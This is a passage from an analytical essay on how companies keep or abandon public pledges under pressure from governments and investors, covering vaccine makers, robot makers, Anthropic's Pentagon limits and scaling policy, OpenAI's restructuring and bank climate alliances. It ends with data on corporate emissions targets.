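By September 2020, the US government had agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses of vaccines that were not yet approved. In July, it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, with payment due only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized or approved the vaccine. In August, it agreed to pay Moderna up to $1.525 billion for the same number, including incentives for timely delivery. President Trump repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready before the November 3 election.

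Many people worried that the government would push a vaccine through too early. Dyer reported that seven drug industry executives published an open letter asking that "political considerations should be put aside". On September 8, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a pledge. Its purpose, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* (2020), was to reassure the public that the companies would not seek premature approval under pressure from the administration.

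The text Pfizer published contains four promises. Two are general ones about safety and ethical standards, and one is to "work to ensure" enough supply. Only the remaining promise is specific enough for an outsider to check. The companies promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing safety and efficacy in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, that met the "requirements of expert regulatory authorities such as FDA".

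The pledge did not specify how long a company had to watch its volunteers for side effects. The FDA wanted at least half of them to be followed for at least two months after their last dose. GBH (2020) reported that the agency also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 among volunteers who had received the placebo.

The two-month rule made a vaccine before the election nearly impossible. Pfizer's trial began on July 27, with doses three weeks apart. To apply by election day, November 3, Pfizer would have had to give half of its volunteers their second dose by September 3, and therefore their first by August 13, 17 days after the trial began.

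A senior official confirmed on October 5 that the White House had blocked the FDA's guidance, arguing that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for it, according to WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House*. Two other officials told GBH that the guidance had only been under review. On the morning of October 6, the FDA included its advice to vaccine makers in briefing papers for an advisory committee, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The FDA published the guidance itself that afternoon. Trump called it "just another political hit job", Roll Call (2020) reported.

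Pfizer and BioNTech applied for US authorization on November 20, 73 days after signing the pledge. Moderna followed on November 30 and Johnson & Johnson on February 4, 2021. All three applications included results from large Phase 3 trials, so the companies kept the promise.

### Why the vaccine pledge held

The simplest explanation is that the companies had promised to do what the FDA would have required anyway. The FDA's guidance was not binding, but the agency decided whether to authorize a vaccine, and its scientists had already given the recommendations to each developer. An early application would probably have failed. The pledge was shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, meaning that it required little the companies would not have done without it.

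The pledge would have mattered more if the White House had forced the FDA to accept less evidence. All nine companies had ruled out applying without Phase 3 results, so a weaker standard would not have produced an earlier vaccine. But the dispute was over the length of follow-up, which the pledge left to regulators, so a company could have applied with only one month of follow-up data and argued that it had kept its word.

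Keeping the promise also required little sacrifice. Pfizer was the only company with a realistic chance of results before the election. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, expected them in late October, while Moderna's had named November 25 as the earliest date for an application, according to Latin Post's *FDA Releases New COVID-19 Vaccine Guidelines Opposed by White House* (2020). Most signatories therefore promised not to do something they could not have done before the election anyway. Pfizer faced a delay of a few weeks. By contrast, a vaccine that people distrusted would have sold badly once the first government orders ran out, and one that harmed people could have ruined its maker.

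Pfizer did make one choice that slowed it down. It had planned to first check its results after 32 volunteers had fallen ill, but after talking to the FDA it dropped this check and waited for more cases. It announced on November 9 that the vaccine worked, and Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding back the news until after the election. Because Pfizer made the change in discussions with its regulator, the delay is weak evidence of the joint pledge's influence.

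The government was also a divided customer. Moncef Slaoui, who helped lead its vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, revealed that the program had urged makers not to apply until they had significant supplies, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. So the officials who bought the vaccine were not the ones demanding haste. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened to cancel a company's contract if it waited, and the government could hardly have made that threat, because it had no vaccine to switch to.

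It also helped that the promise only had to last a short time. The political pressure was strongest before the election, which came only 56 days after the signing, and each company had fulfilled the checkable part of its pledge once it submitted its application. There was no time for public attention to fade or for a new chief executive to reconsider.

Joint action probably contributed least to the outcome. It assured Pfizer that no rival would get ahead with weaker data, but Pfizer's closest rivals were weeks behind. It may have done more for public confidence, since a pledge from nine companies was more reassuring than a pledge from one.

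### The robot makers' pledge

On October 6, 2022, six companies that make walking and wheeled robots or their software published an open letter about weaponized robots. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. They had discussed the subject for about a year, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), and people had recently publicized homemade attempts to put guns on commercial robots.

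Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) reproduces the letter. The companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' planned uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

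The first promise is fairly precise, but the letter includes no reporting duty, outside inspector or penalty, and does not require a company to act if a customer arms a robot. A company that built a robot specially for an army could also argue that the robot was not "general-purpose".

Ghost Robotics, an American military contractor, did not sign the pledge and has built armed prototypes, as Cheddar reported. An army that wanted an armed robot dog could therefore get one without persuading any of the six signatories to break their promise.

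The most serious questions concern Unitree, a Chinese company that sells far cheaper robots than Boston Dynamics. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Unitree's brand name was clearly visible on the robot, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. Kharon, a commercial research firm, describes an army propaganda video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 fires a rifle mounted on its back. That July a Chinese college used two armed Unitree robots in a military training exercise, and one of them launched a rocket.

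None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot or sold one to be armed. The company has said it does not sell to China's military, and how the army got the robots remains unclear. A Go2 costs $1,600, according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), so an army could buy one as a hobbyist would and attach a rifle. US Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023, and nobody suggests that Unitree helped them.

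The procurement records are harder to reconcile with the promise to review customers. Kharon found at least eight university customers with licenses for classified defense research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, wrote in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen the documents, but the university is known for weapons research, so even a brief review should have raised questions.

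Unitree also depends on the Chinese state. According to a government document that Kharon reviewed, emergency state funding saved the company from possible collapse in 2017, and state-backed funds invested in it in 2025. A political scientist at the RAND Corporation told Kharon that Chinese rules on military information would make it illegal for Unitree to disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. In the model's terms, P is potentially very large and d is low. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). The listing is an accusation by a rival government. The public evidence does not prove that Unitree broke its promise, but it gives good reason to doubt that the company reviewed its customers as promised.

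Boston Dynamics has put its own ban into its terms of service, NewsX reported. The company's current *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), which cover its robot dog, also reject any conflicting terms in a customer's order. A government agency therefore can't override the company's conditions just by adding a clause to its purchase order, and would need Boston Dynamics to agree.

An opportunity for such a request may come soon. *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots without inviting competing bids. Selling the robots would break no promise, because the 2022 letter covers weapons but not surveillance. If the agency later wanted to arm one, Boston Dynamics would be in a strong position to refuse, because an agency that skips competitive bidding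 presumably considers Spot hard to replace.

### The antitrust objection

Competitors who agree not to sell something risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some joint refusals to deal as illegal without examining the reasons for them. There is good reason for concern, because a group of companies that can deny a product to a government for a good purpose can also do it to raise the price.

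The closest precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, a 1990 US Supreme Court case. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at public expense, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defense for the poor, but the court held that their boycott was illegal price-fixing.

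Defenders of joint ethical refusals can reply that the lawyers wanted more money, while robot makers who turn down military orders earn less. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction between the lawyers' boycott and one in which Black residents of a Mississippi county stopped buying from white merchants to demand equal treatment. It had ruled in 1982 that the Constitution protected the Mississippi boycott, whose participants sought no special advantage in the market. But those participants were customers, not competing sellers, so the precedent may not protect companies.

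A good purpose may not make a joint promise legal either. In 1978 the court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, holding that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A government could likewise argue that elected officials should decide whether robots may carry guns. The Pentagon's defenders made the same argument about Anthropic's limits.

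Companies can lower the legal risk in several ways, though some of them weaken the promise. The vaccine makers tied their pledge to standards that regulators were already setting, which restricted competition very little. Companies can also decide separately and announce their decisions, as the makers of execution drugs did, because similar conduct without an agreement is generally lawful. Each company is then less sure of what the others will do, so π is lower. Joint lobbying for a legal ban has strong legal protection, and the robot makers used their letter to ask policymakers to prohibit misuse of their products. Such a law would also bind companies that never signed the letter.

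No regulator appears to have challenged the vaccine or robot pledge. But the federal government enforces antitrust law, so when it is the customer, it can add an antitrust investigation to its other threats. An investigation is costly even if the company eventually wins. Officials in several US states have used antitrust arguments against banks' climate alliances.

### Promises with an end date

A promise can also be limited in time. The clearest example is one Pfizer made at President Trump's request. On July 1, 2018, the company raised the US prices of about 100 drugs. Trump wrote on July 9 that Pfizer "should be ashamed", and the next day, after speaking with him, its then chief executive, Ian Read, postponed the increases until the end of the year or until Trump's plan to lower drug prices took effect, whichever came first.

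The government pays for a large share of American medicines through public insurance, but at the time the law barred Medicare, the program for older people, from negotiating drug prices. Trump's influence therefore came mostly from publicity and the threat of new rules. This case differs from most of the others because the powerful customer obtained a promise instead of wanting one removed.

The promise cost Pfizer little. On a drug with yearly sales of $1 billion, delaying a 5 percent increase by six months costs about $25 million if sales volumes don't change. On November 16, ten days after the congressional elections, Pfizer announced that it would raise the prices of 41 drugs in January. It had kept its word, and the president had gained a few months of lower prices. Nobody could dispute when the promise ended, because it had a set end date.

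### Who decides when a pandemic is over

AstraZeneca, which developed its vaccine with Oxford University, promised in 2020 to supply it "at no profit during the pandemic" (University of Oxford, 2020). The promise's duration depended on the word "pandemic", which the public promise did not define.

At least one private document defined the pandemic period. In October 2020 the Financial Times revealed a memorandum between AstraZeneca and Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute. According to Business Recorder's *AstraZeneca could profit from COVID-19 vaccine as early as July*, the memorandum said the "Pandemic Period" would end on July 1, 2021, unless AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", considered that the pandemic was continuing. The deal covered 100 million doses for $300 million, or $3 each, according to The Hindu's *Reneging on the ‘no-profit pledge’ to supply Oxford vaccine*. Doctors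 Without Borders objected that AstraZeneca had given itself the power to declare the pandemic over while people were still expected to be suffering from it.

AstraZeneca did not use that power in July. In November 2021 it announced that it would move to "modest profitability" on new orders, and its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said COVID-19 was becoming endemic, meaning permanently present at a steadier level. Meyer (2021), in *AstraZeneca shifts away from nonprofit model for its COVID-19 vaccine*, reported that existing orders and sales to low-income countries would stay at cost. The company thus narrowed its promise, but Oxfam accused it of breaking it, noting that 98 percent of people in the poorest countries were not yet fully vaccinated. Oxfam also said AstraZeneca had promised never to profit in any low- or middle-income country, and that many middle-income countries would now lose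 the no-profit price.

AstraZeneca had a reasonable defense. By then it had supplied vaccine at cost for most of a year, while Pfizer expected $36 billion in vaccine revenue for 2021. It might never have made the promise without a way to end it. But the governments buying the vaccine stood to gain if the pandemic was considered ongoing, and AstraZeneca did not need their agreement to declare it over.

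Moderna's promise led to a court ruling on the same question. On October 8, 2020, the company pledged that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against makers of vaccines meant to combat the pandemic. Its president, Stephen Hoge, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that investors had started to notice that Moderna's patents might apply to rival vaccines. Doctors Without Borders (2020) considered the pledge too narrow because it covered patents but not the know-how a manufacturer would need.

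On March 7, 2022, Moderna (2022) made the pledge permanent for vaccines intended solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It wrote that supply elsewhere was "no longer a barrier to access" and that it expected other companies to respect its patents there. That August it began suing Pfizer and BioNTech, which replied that the pledge had given them permission until the pandemic ended. The High Court of Justice's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024) sets out three possible end dates for the United Kingdom.

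| End of the promise | Reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Moderna argued that the UK had more vaccine than it needed | 9 months |
| March 7, 2022 | Moderna withdrew the pledge, as the judge found | 17 months |
| May 5, 2023 | Pfizer and BioNTech relied on the end of the World Health Organization's emergency | Almost 31 months |

Mr Justice Richards rejected Moderna's date. A pandemic affects the whole world, so it can't end country by country, and when Moderna made the pledge nobody knew whether vaccines would work well enough to end it. If he had to choose, he preferred the later date, but he found that the pledge gave no clear way to identify when the pandemic ended.

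The choice did not matter, because Moderna's 2020 statement included the standard paragraph that American companies add to press releases to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The paragraph described Moderna's forward-looking statements as "neither promises nor guarantees", and the judge concluded that Moderna had reserved the right to change its mind. Pfizer and BioNTech also accepted that they had not relied on the pledge when making their vaccine, which weakened their claim that the pledge had become binding. They could use the patents only until Moderna withdrew the permission.

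Contreras (2024) argues in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* that the judge gave far too much weight to text that probably played no part in Moderna's original thinking. Companies in computing, telecommunications and other industries rely on patent pledges, and he fears they will trust them less if patent owners can withdraw them at will. The ruling gave the pledge some legal force, since Moderna could not treat its rivals' earlier use as infringement. Still, a company that wants to rely on another's public promise would be safer asking for a contract, as the judge suggested.

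The companies' wider patent dispute was continuing in Britain and Delaware in March 2026, according to ip fray's *Moderna, Genevant, Arbutus settle global mRNA patent infringement dispute*. The UK Court of Appeal upheld one of Moderna's patents in August 2025, while results in other countries have been mixed, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

When a promise doesn't define when it ends, R, what a company loses by openly withdrawing it, is very low. The company can say the promise has run its course, and critics have to argue about what a word means. Moderna could have avoided much of this by tying its pledge to the World Health Organization's emergency declaration, already eight months old by then, and by not reserving the right to change its mind.

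## Pressure from investors

Investor pressure is harder to document than the Pentagon's ultimatum. A government that wants a company to break a promise has to ask, which may leave a record, but investors often don't need to. Managers may drop a promise before anyone complains if they expect it to lower the company's value or deter its next investor. Investor pressure is also hard to separate from competition, which companies cite more often as their reason for dropping promises.

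### The price and supply of capital

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, reports that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, which gave the new investors about 7.9 percent of the company. If a promise had led them to value the company 10 percent lower (an invented figure), the same $30 billion would have bought 8.8 percent. The extra share is worth about $3 billion, 15 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

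Investors also magnify a customer's threats. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at about $19 billion in early March, so investors were valuing it at roughly 20 times revenue. If that ratio held, a lasting loss of $1 billion a year from nervous customers would lower its value by about $20 billion. Many people expected Anthropic to go public soon, and employees were already selling some of their shares to investors. Staff who might have resigned over a broken promise therefore had a financial reason to want the dispute settled.

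Shareholder votes mattered less here than at Pfizer, because Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic through shares without voting rights. But Anthropic also depended on Amazon to supply its computing power and host its classified work for the government.

Investors sometimes want a company to keep its promise, as New York's pension fund did at Pfizer and European shareholders did before Textron stopped making cluster munitions. Anthropic's investors were divided over its position toward the Pentagon. Among those Mathews interviewed, Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a "net positive" and thought Amodei had done the right thing in any case. Some of Anthropic's early investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible, and knew the company's views on safety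 when they invested.

The larger investors mostly wanted to calm the dispute. According to Reuters, venture capital firms looked for a solution, some investors called contacts in the Trump administration, and one person briefed on the matter complained of "an ego and diplomacy problem". The investors wanted to avoid the supply-chain designation, and some thought that Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and consumers. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Another investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. The two limits therefore survived some investor pressure that was divided and fairly mild.

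### Anthropic and Gulf money

In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling a stake in Anthropic worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The public learned of this position through news reports, so no official text defined which governments it covered or how long it would last.

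In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI. He still opposed building the largest AI data centers there because, unlike a purely financial stake, they would give authoritarian governments control over the technology itself.

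Critics could reply that Amodei had long argued for keeping AI out of the hands of autocracies, and he predicted that people would accuse him of hypocrisy. He also raised the more practical objection that a fund with no vote already has some influence if it might join the next round, because the company does not want to lose the money the fund may offer later.

In September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Read literally, the company's 2024 position covered only Saudi Arabia, so Qatar's investment did not break it. Amodei's discomfort suggests that the company had meant the position to apply more broadly.

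No Gulf fund is known to have asked Anthropic to change its position. Anthropic wanted capital to compete with rivals that were already raising money in the region, and the funds were among the few investors large enough to provide it. Competition and investor pressure therefore can't really be separated in this case.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to what the company's models could do. For example, the policy required stricter protections if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

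The promise had an escape clause from the start. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the clause grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to press the US government for regulation.

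Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

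| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and took on new duties, including publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

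Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since a RAND report had called the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund note that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to stop.

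The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" on which people had relied. He quotes critics who say employees described the policy as binding and used it to answer doubts about the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the change, conceded that he and colleagues had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. Critics also fear that other companies will now weaken their own policies, many of which were modeled on Anthropic's.

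Williams and Freund were critical at first but became mildly favorable. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred that Anthropic withdraw its promise openly rather than keep one it would not follow. This is a fair defense of how Anthropic withdrew the promise, but a weaker one of having made it, because the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The new promise to match careful rivals will also rarely apply, because it requires every rival to be careful.

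None of Anthropic's stated reasons concerns investors, and no investor is known to have asked for the change. Thomas said staff were discussing something like the new policy by January 2025, almost a year before the Pentagon dispute became serious. Still, a pause would have hurt Anthropic, whose valuation assumed rapid growth. Competition alone is enough to explain the decision, because even a company that needed no outside money would fall behind if it paused.

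The new text makes it possible to distinguish investor pressure from competitive pressure later. When Anthropic is clearly ahead, it can't cite competition as its reason for continuing, but its investors would dislike a delay just as much. If it then releases a model without the promised safety argument, pressure from investors or its own commercial ambitions would be the more likely explanation.

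### Two promises in one month

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Two days later, Anthropic refused what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, according to Fortune (2026). The same leaders gave up one promise and defended another in the same week.

| | Promise to pause | Two limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping it | None yet; later, perhaps the company's place at the frontier | A contract worth about 1 percent of revenue, plus punishments that Anthropic put at billions |
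| Specificity | Unclear thresholds, later safeguards mostly undefined, an escape clause | Two named uses, with few definitions |
| Public attention | Mainly people who follow AI safety | Front-page news; Claude became the most downloaded app |
| Who wanted it gone | Anthropic's own leadership | The Pentagon, with a public deadline |

Future losses predict Anthropic's choices better than immediate losses, which predict the wrong result. Anthropic kept the promise that had brought a threat of ruinous punishment from the Pentagon and dropped its promise to pause, which was not losing it any sales. The Pentagon's punishments were severe, but courts could limit them, whereas a pause might have lasted for years while competitors continued.

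The limits had the advantage of being more specific than the pause promise and getting more attention. Anyone could understand a refusal to let AI kill without human control, and customers rewarded it within days. The pause promise depended on capability tests that even Anthropic found ambiguous. Newspapers covered its removal, but customers did not move in comparable numbers.

The leaders' beliefs probably mattered most. In the model, V, the value they placed on the principle, was high for the limits but may have been negative for the pause, since they had come to think that stopping alone would make the world less safe. Employees seem to have held similar views. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original policy but considered the new one better. Few people resign over a change they agree with, so W, the damage from losing staff, was low too.

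Zvi concludes that a company is more likely to take a stand now than to keep a promise to take one later. The comparison fits his view but can't prove it, because the two promises differed in cost, wording, the attention they received and how much the leaders supported them.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its nonprofit

OpenAI is the best-documented case of investors demanding a change. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment. OpenAI told the first investors to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". They could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so if a $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the rest.

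Later investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of that year. Anthropic's investors did not have contract terms like these.

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Charities and former employees objected that this would hand a charity's power to investors. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still dropped the profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely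 to dominate AI, and that with many strong competitors OpenAI needed "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Competition may have been part of the reason, but investors had also set a deadline in their funding terms.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a share worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take out a total of C before the nonprofit received everything else. If the company pays out a total of X, the nonprofit would get X − C under the old arrangement and 0.26X under the new one. The old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once X exceeds about 1.35C. The foundation therefore gained if OpenAI is moderately successful and lost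 if it becomes the enormously profitable company its founders designed the cap for.

The attorneys general protected the nonprofit foundation's control of OpenAI more than its financial interest. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the foundation retains control of the new company. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, OpenAI committed to Delaware that the foundation alone would appoint and remove the company's directors, that the company would put public safety and security above shareholders' interests, and that OpenAI would tell the attorney general in advance about major changes in governance. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a product.

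Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on it. The two boards also share directors. OpenAI promised only that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board, so most of the directors responsible for overseeing the company may also be on its board.

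OpenAI dropped its profit cap, a promise that investors could bargain away. The nonprofit kept control because the law protects charitable assets and two public officials could have opposed the deal. In the model, L, the legal cost of breaking a promise, was high for nonprofit control and close to zero for the cap.

### Promises by banks and funds

Banks and funds also make promises about whom they will finance, and their clients can pressure them over those promises. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with United Nations backing, promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican officials in the United States accused them of boycotting oil and gas companies. Texas law bars public contracts with firms that do so, and the state's attorney general examined whether members could keep underwriting public bonds there.

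The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 6, 2024, and January 7, 2025. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the rule that their targets should be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and in October the members voted to shut the alliance down. American officials objected to membership itself, so loosening the rule could not satisfy them.

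Departing banks generally said they would pursue their own climate targets. Environmental groups replied that without common rules it would be harder to compare banks or notice when one fell short. A bank could leave just by announcing it, while one that stayed risked losing bond business and facing an antitrust investigation. Once the largest American members had gone, the others had less reason to think their restraint would affect which projects got financed.

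Many sustainable funds had excluded companies that earned a large part of their revenue from arms. In early 2025, as European governments planned to rearm against Russia, Allianz Global Investors and UBS's asset management business eased such rules. They argued, as many politicians did, that defending a democracy could be compatible with sustainable investing. Critics answered that savers had chosen these funds partly to avoid arms makers.

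Rising share prices had also made the exclusions expensive. Suppose defense companies make up 3 percent of the market and gain 60 percent in a year, while everything else gains 10 percent. A fund that excludes them earns 10 percent when the market earns 11.5, which puts pressure on a manager whose clients compare returns. The fund managers may have sincerely changed their minds about defense, but they did so when excluding it had begun to hurt their returns relative to the market.

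Funds mostly kept their exclusions for weapons that international treaties ban, including cluster munitions. The investor pressure that helped push Textron out of the cluster munitions business therefore still exists, although investors have become less reluctant to finance arms in general.

### Whether legal form protects a promise

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which means their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Each also has a separate body meant to protect its mission.

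| Arrangement | What it can block | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | A shareholder's claim that directors must put profit first | None known in which it stopped a company from dropping a promise |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Through the directors it appoints, board decisions; some risk reports directly | Has appointed directors; not known to have blocked a decision |
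| OpenAI's nonprofit | Board appointments; through its safety committee, a product release | Its board dismissed Altman in 2023 and reversed itself within days; the committee is not known to have stopped a release |

The benefit corporation form mainly allows, rather than requires, directors to turn down profitable work for the sake of the public purpose without breaking their duty to shareholders. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and that purpose, and they need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public who relied on a promise can't sue on this ground. Owners can also give up the form. Elon Musk's xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation by May 2024, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

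Anthropic designed its trust to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares, so a higher valuation does not enrich them. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board can also change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The board approved removing the pause promise, and nothing public suggests that the trustees objected.

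The trust's role has grown since then. Under version 3.0, both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust also gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers could delay a decision or expose a weak argument, but the company and its board wrote them into the policy and can remove them the same way.

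OpenAI's old nonprofit board had stronger powers and used them. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Investors pushed for his return, and many employees were about to sell shares at a high valuation. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit had never tried to impose its will, but supports his doubts about how much control it had. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company could hardly have operated without the money, computers and skills that Microsoft and the staff controlled.

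The new foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. If its safety committee stopped a major release and OpenAI's value fell by 5 percent, the foundation's stake would lose about $6.5 billion, money it could otherwise have spent on charitable work.

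## What counts of many promises show

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises differed in cost, wording and publicity, so comparing a few of them can't show how much each feature matters. Larger samples can show this better. Researchers have followed more than a thousand corporate climate targets to their deadlines, and others have graded AI companies' promises to the White House and their promises about elections. But in most of these samples, no customer seems to have asked the companies to give up their promises. The main exception is the US government's campaign against diversity programs at its contractors, in which it made the same demand of thousands of suppliers.

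### Climate targets that ended in 2020

An emissions target is easier to grade than most promises because it contains a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. The companies had reported their own targets and progress to CDP, an organization that collects climate data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

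By 2021, 633 companies had met their targets, 88 had reported missing them, and 320 had stopped reporting on them without having met them. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Group | Companies | Met the target | Reported missing it | Stopped reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,041 | 61% | 8% | 31% |
| Low-emission industries | 358 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| High-emission industries | 683 | 56% | 10% | 34% |
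| Less news coverage of their emissions | 509 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| More news coverage of their emissions | 510 | 64% | 7% | 30% |
| No mandatory environmental disclosure | 291 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Mandatory environmental disclosure | 750 | 57% | 9% | 34% |

Some of the 320 companies had probably replaced an old target with a stricter one, but many were on course to miss their targets. Jiang and colleagues could check this for companies that had promised a fixed cut in total emissions, by comparing the target with the emissions each company later disclosed. Of these companies, 63.2 percent would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 200 more companies missed their targets, and companies publicly admitted fewer than a third of all failures. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15 percent of the companies that went silent did so in 2020. The study also left out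 companies that stopped reporting to CDP, so the true number of lapsed targets may be higher.

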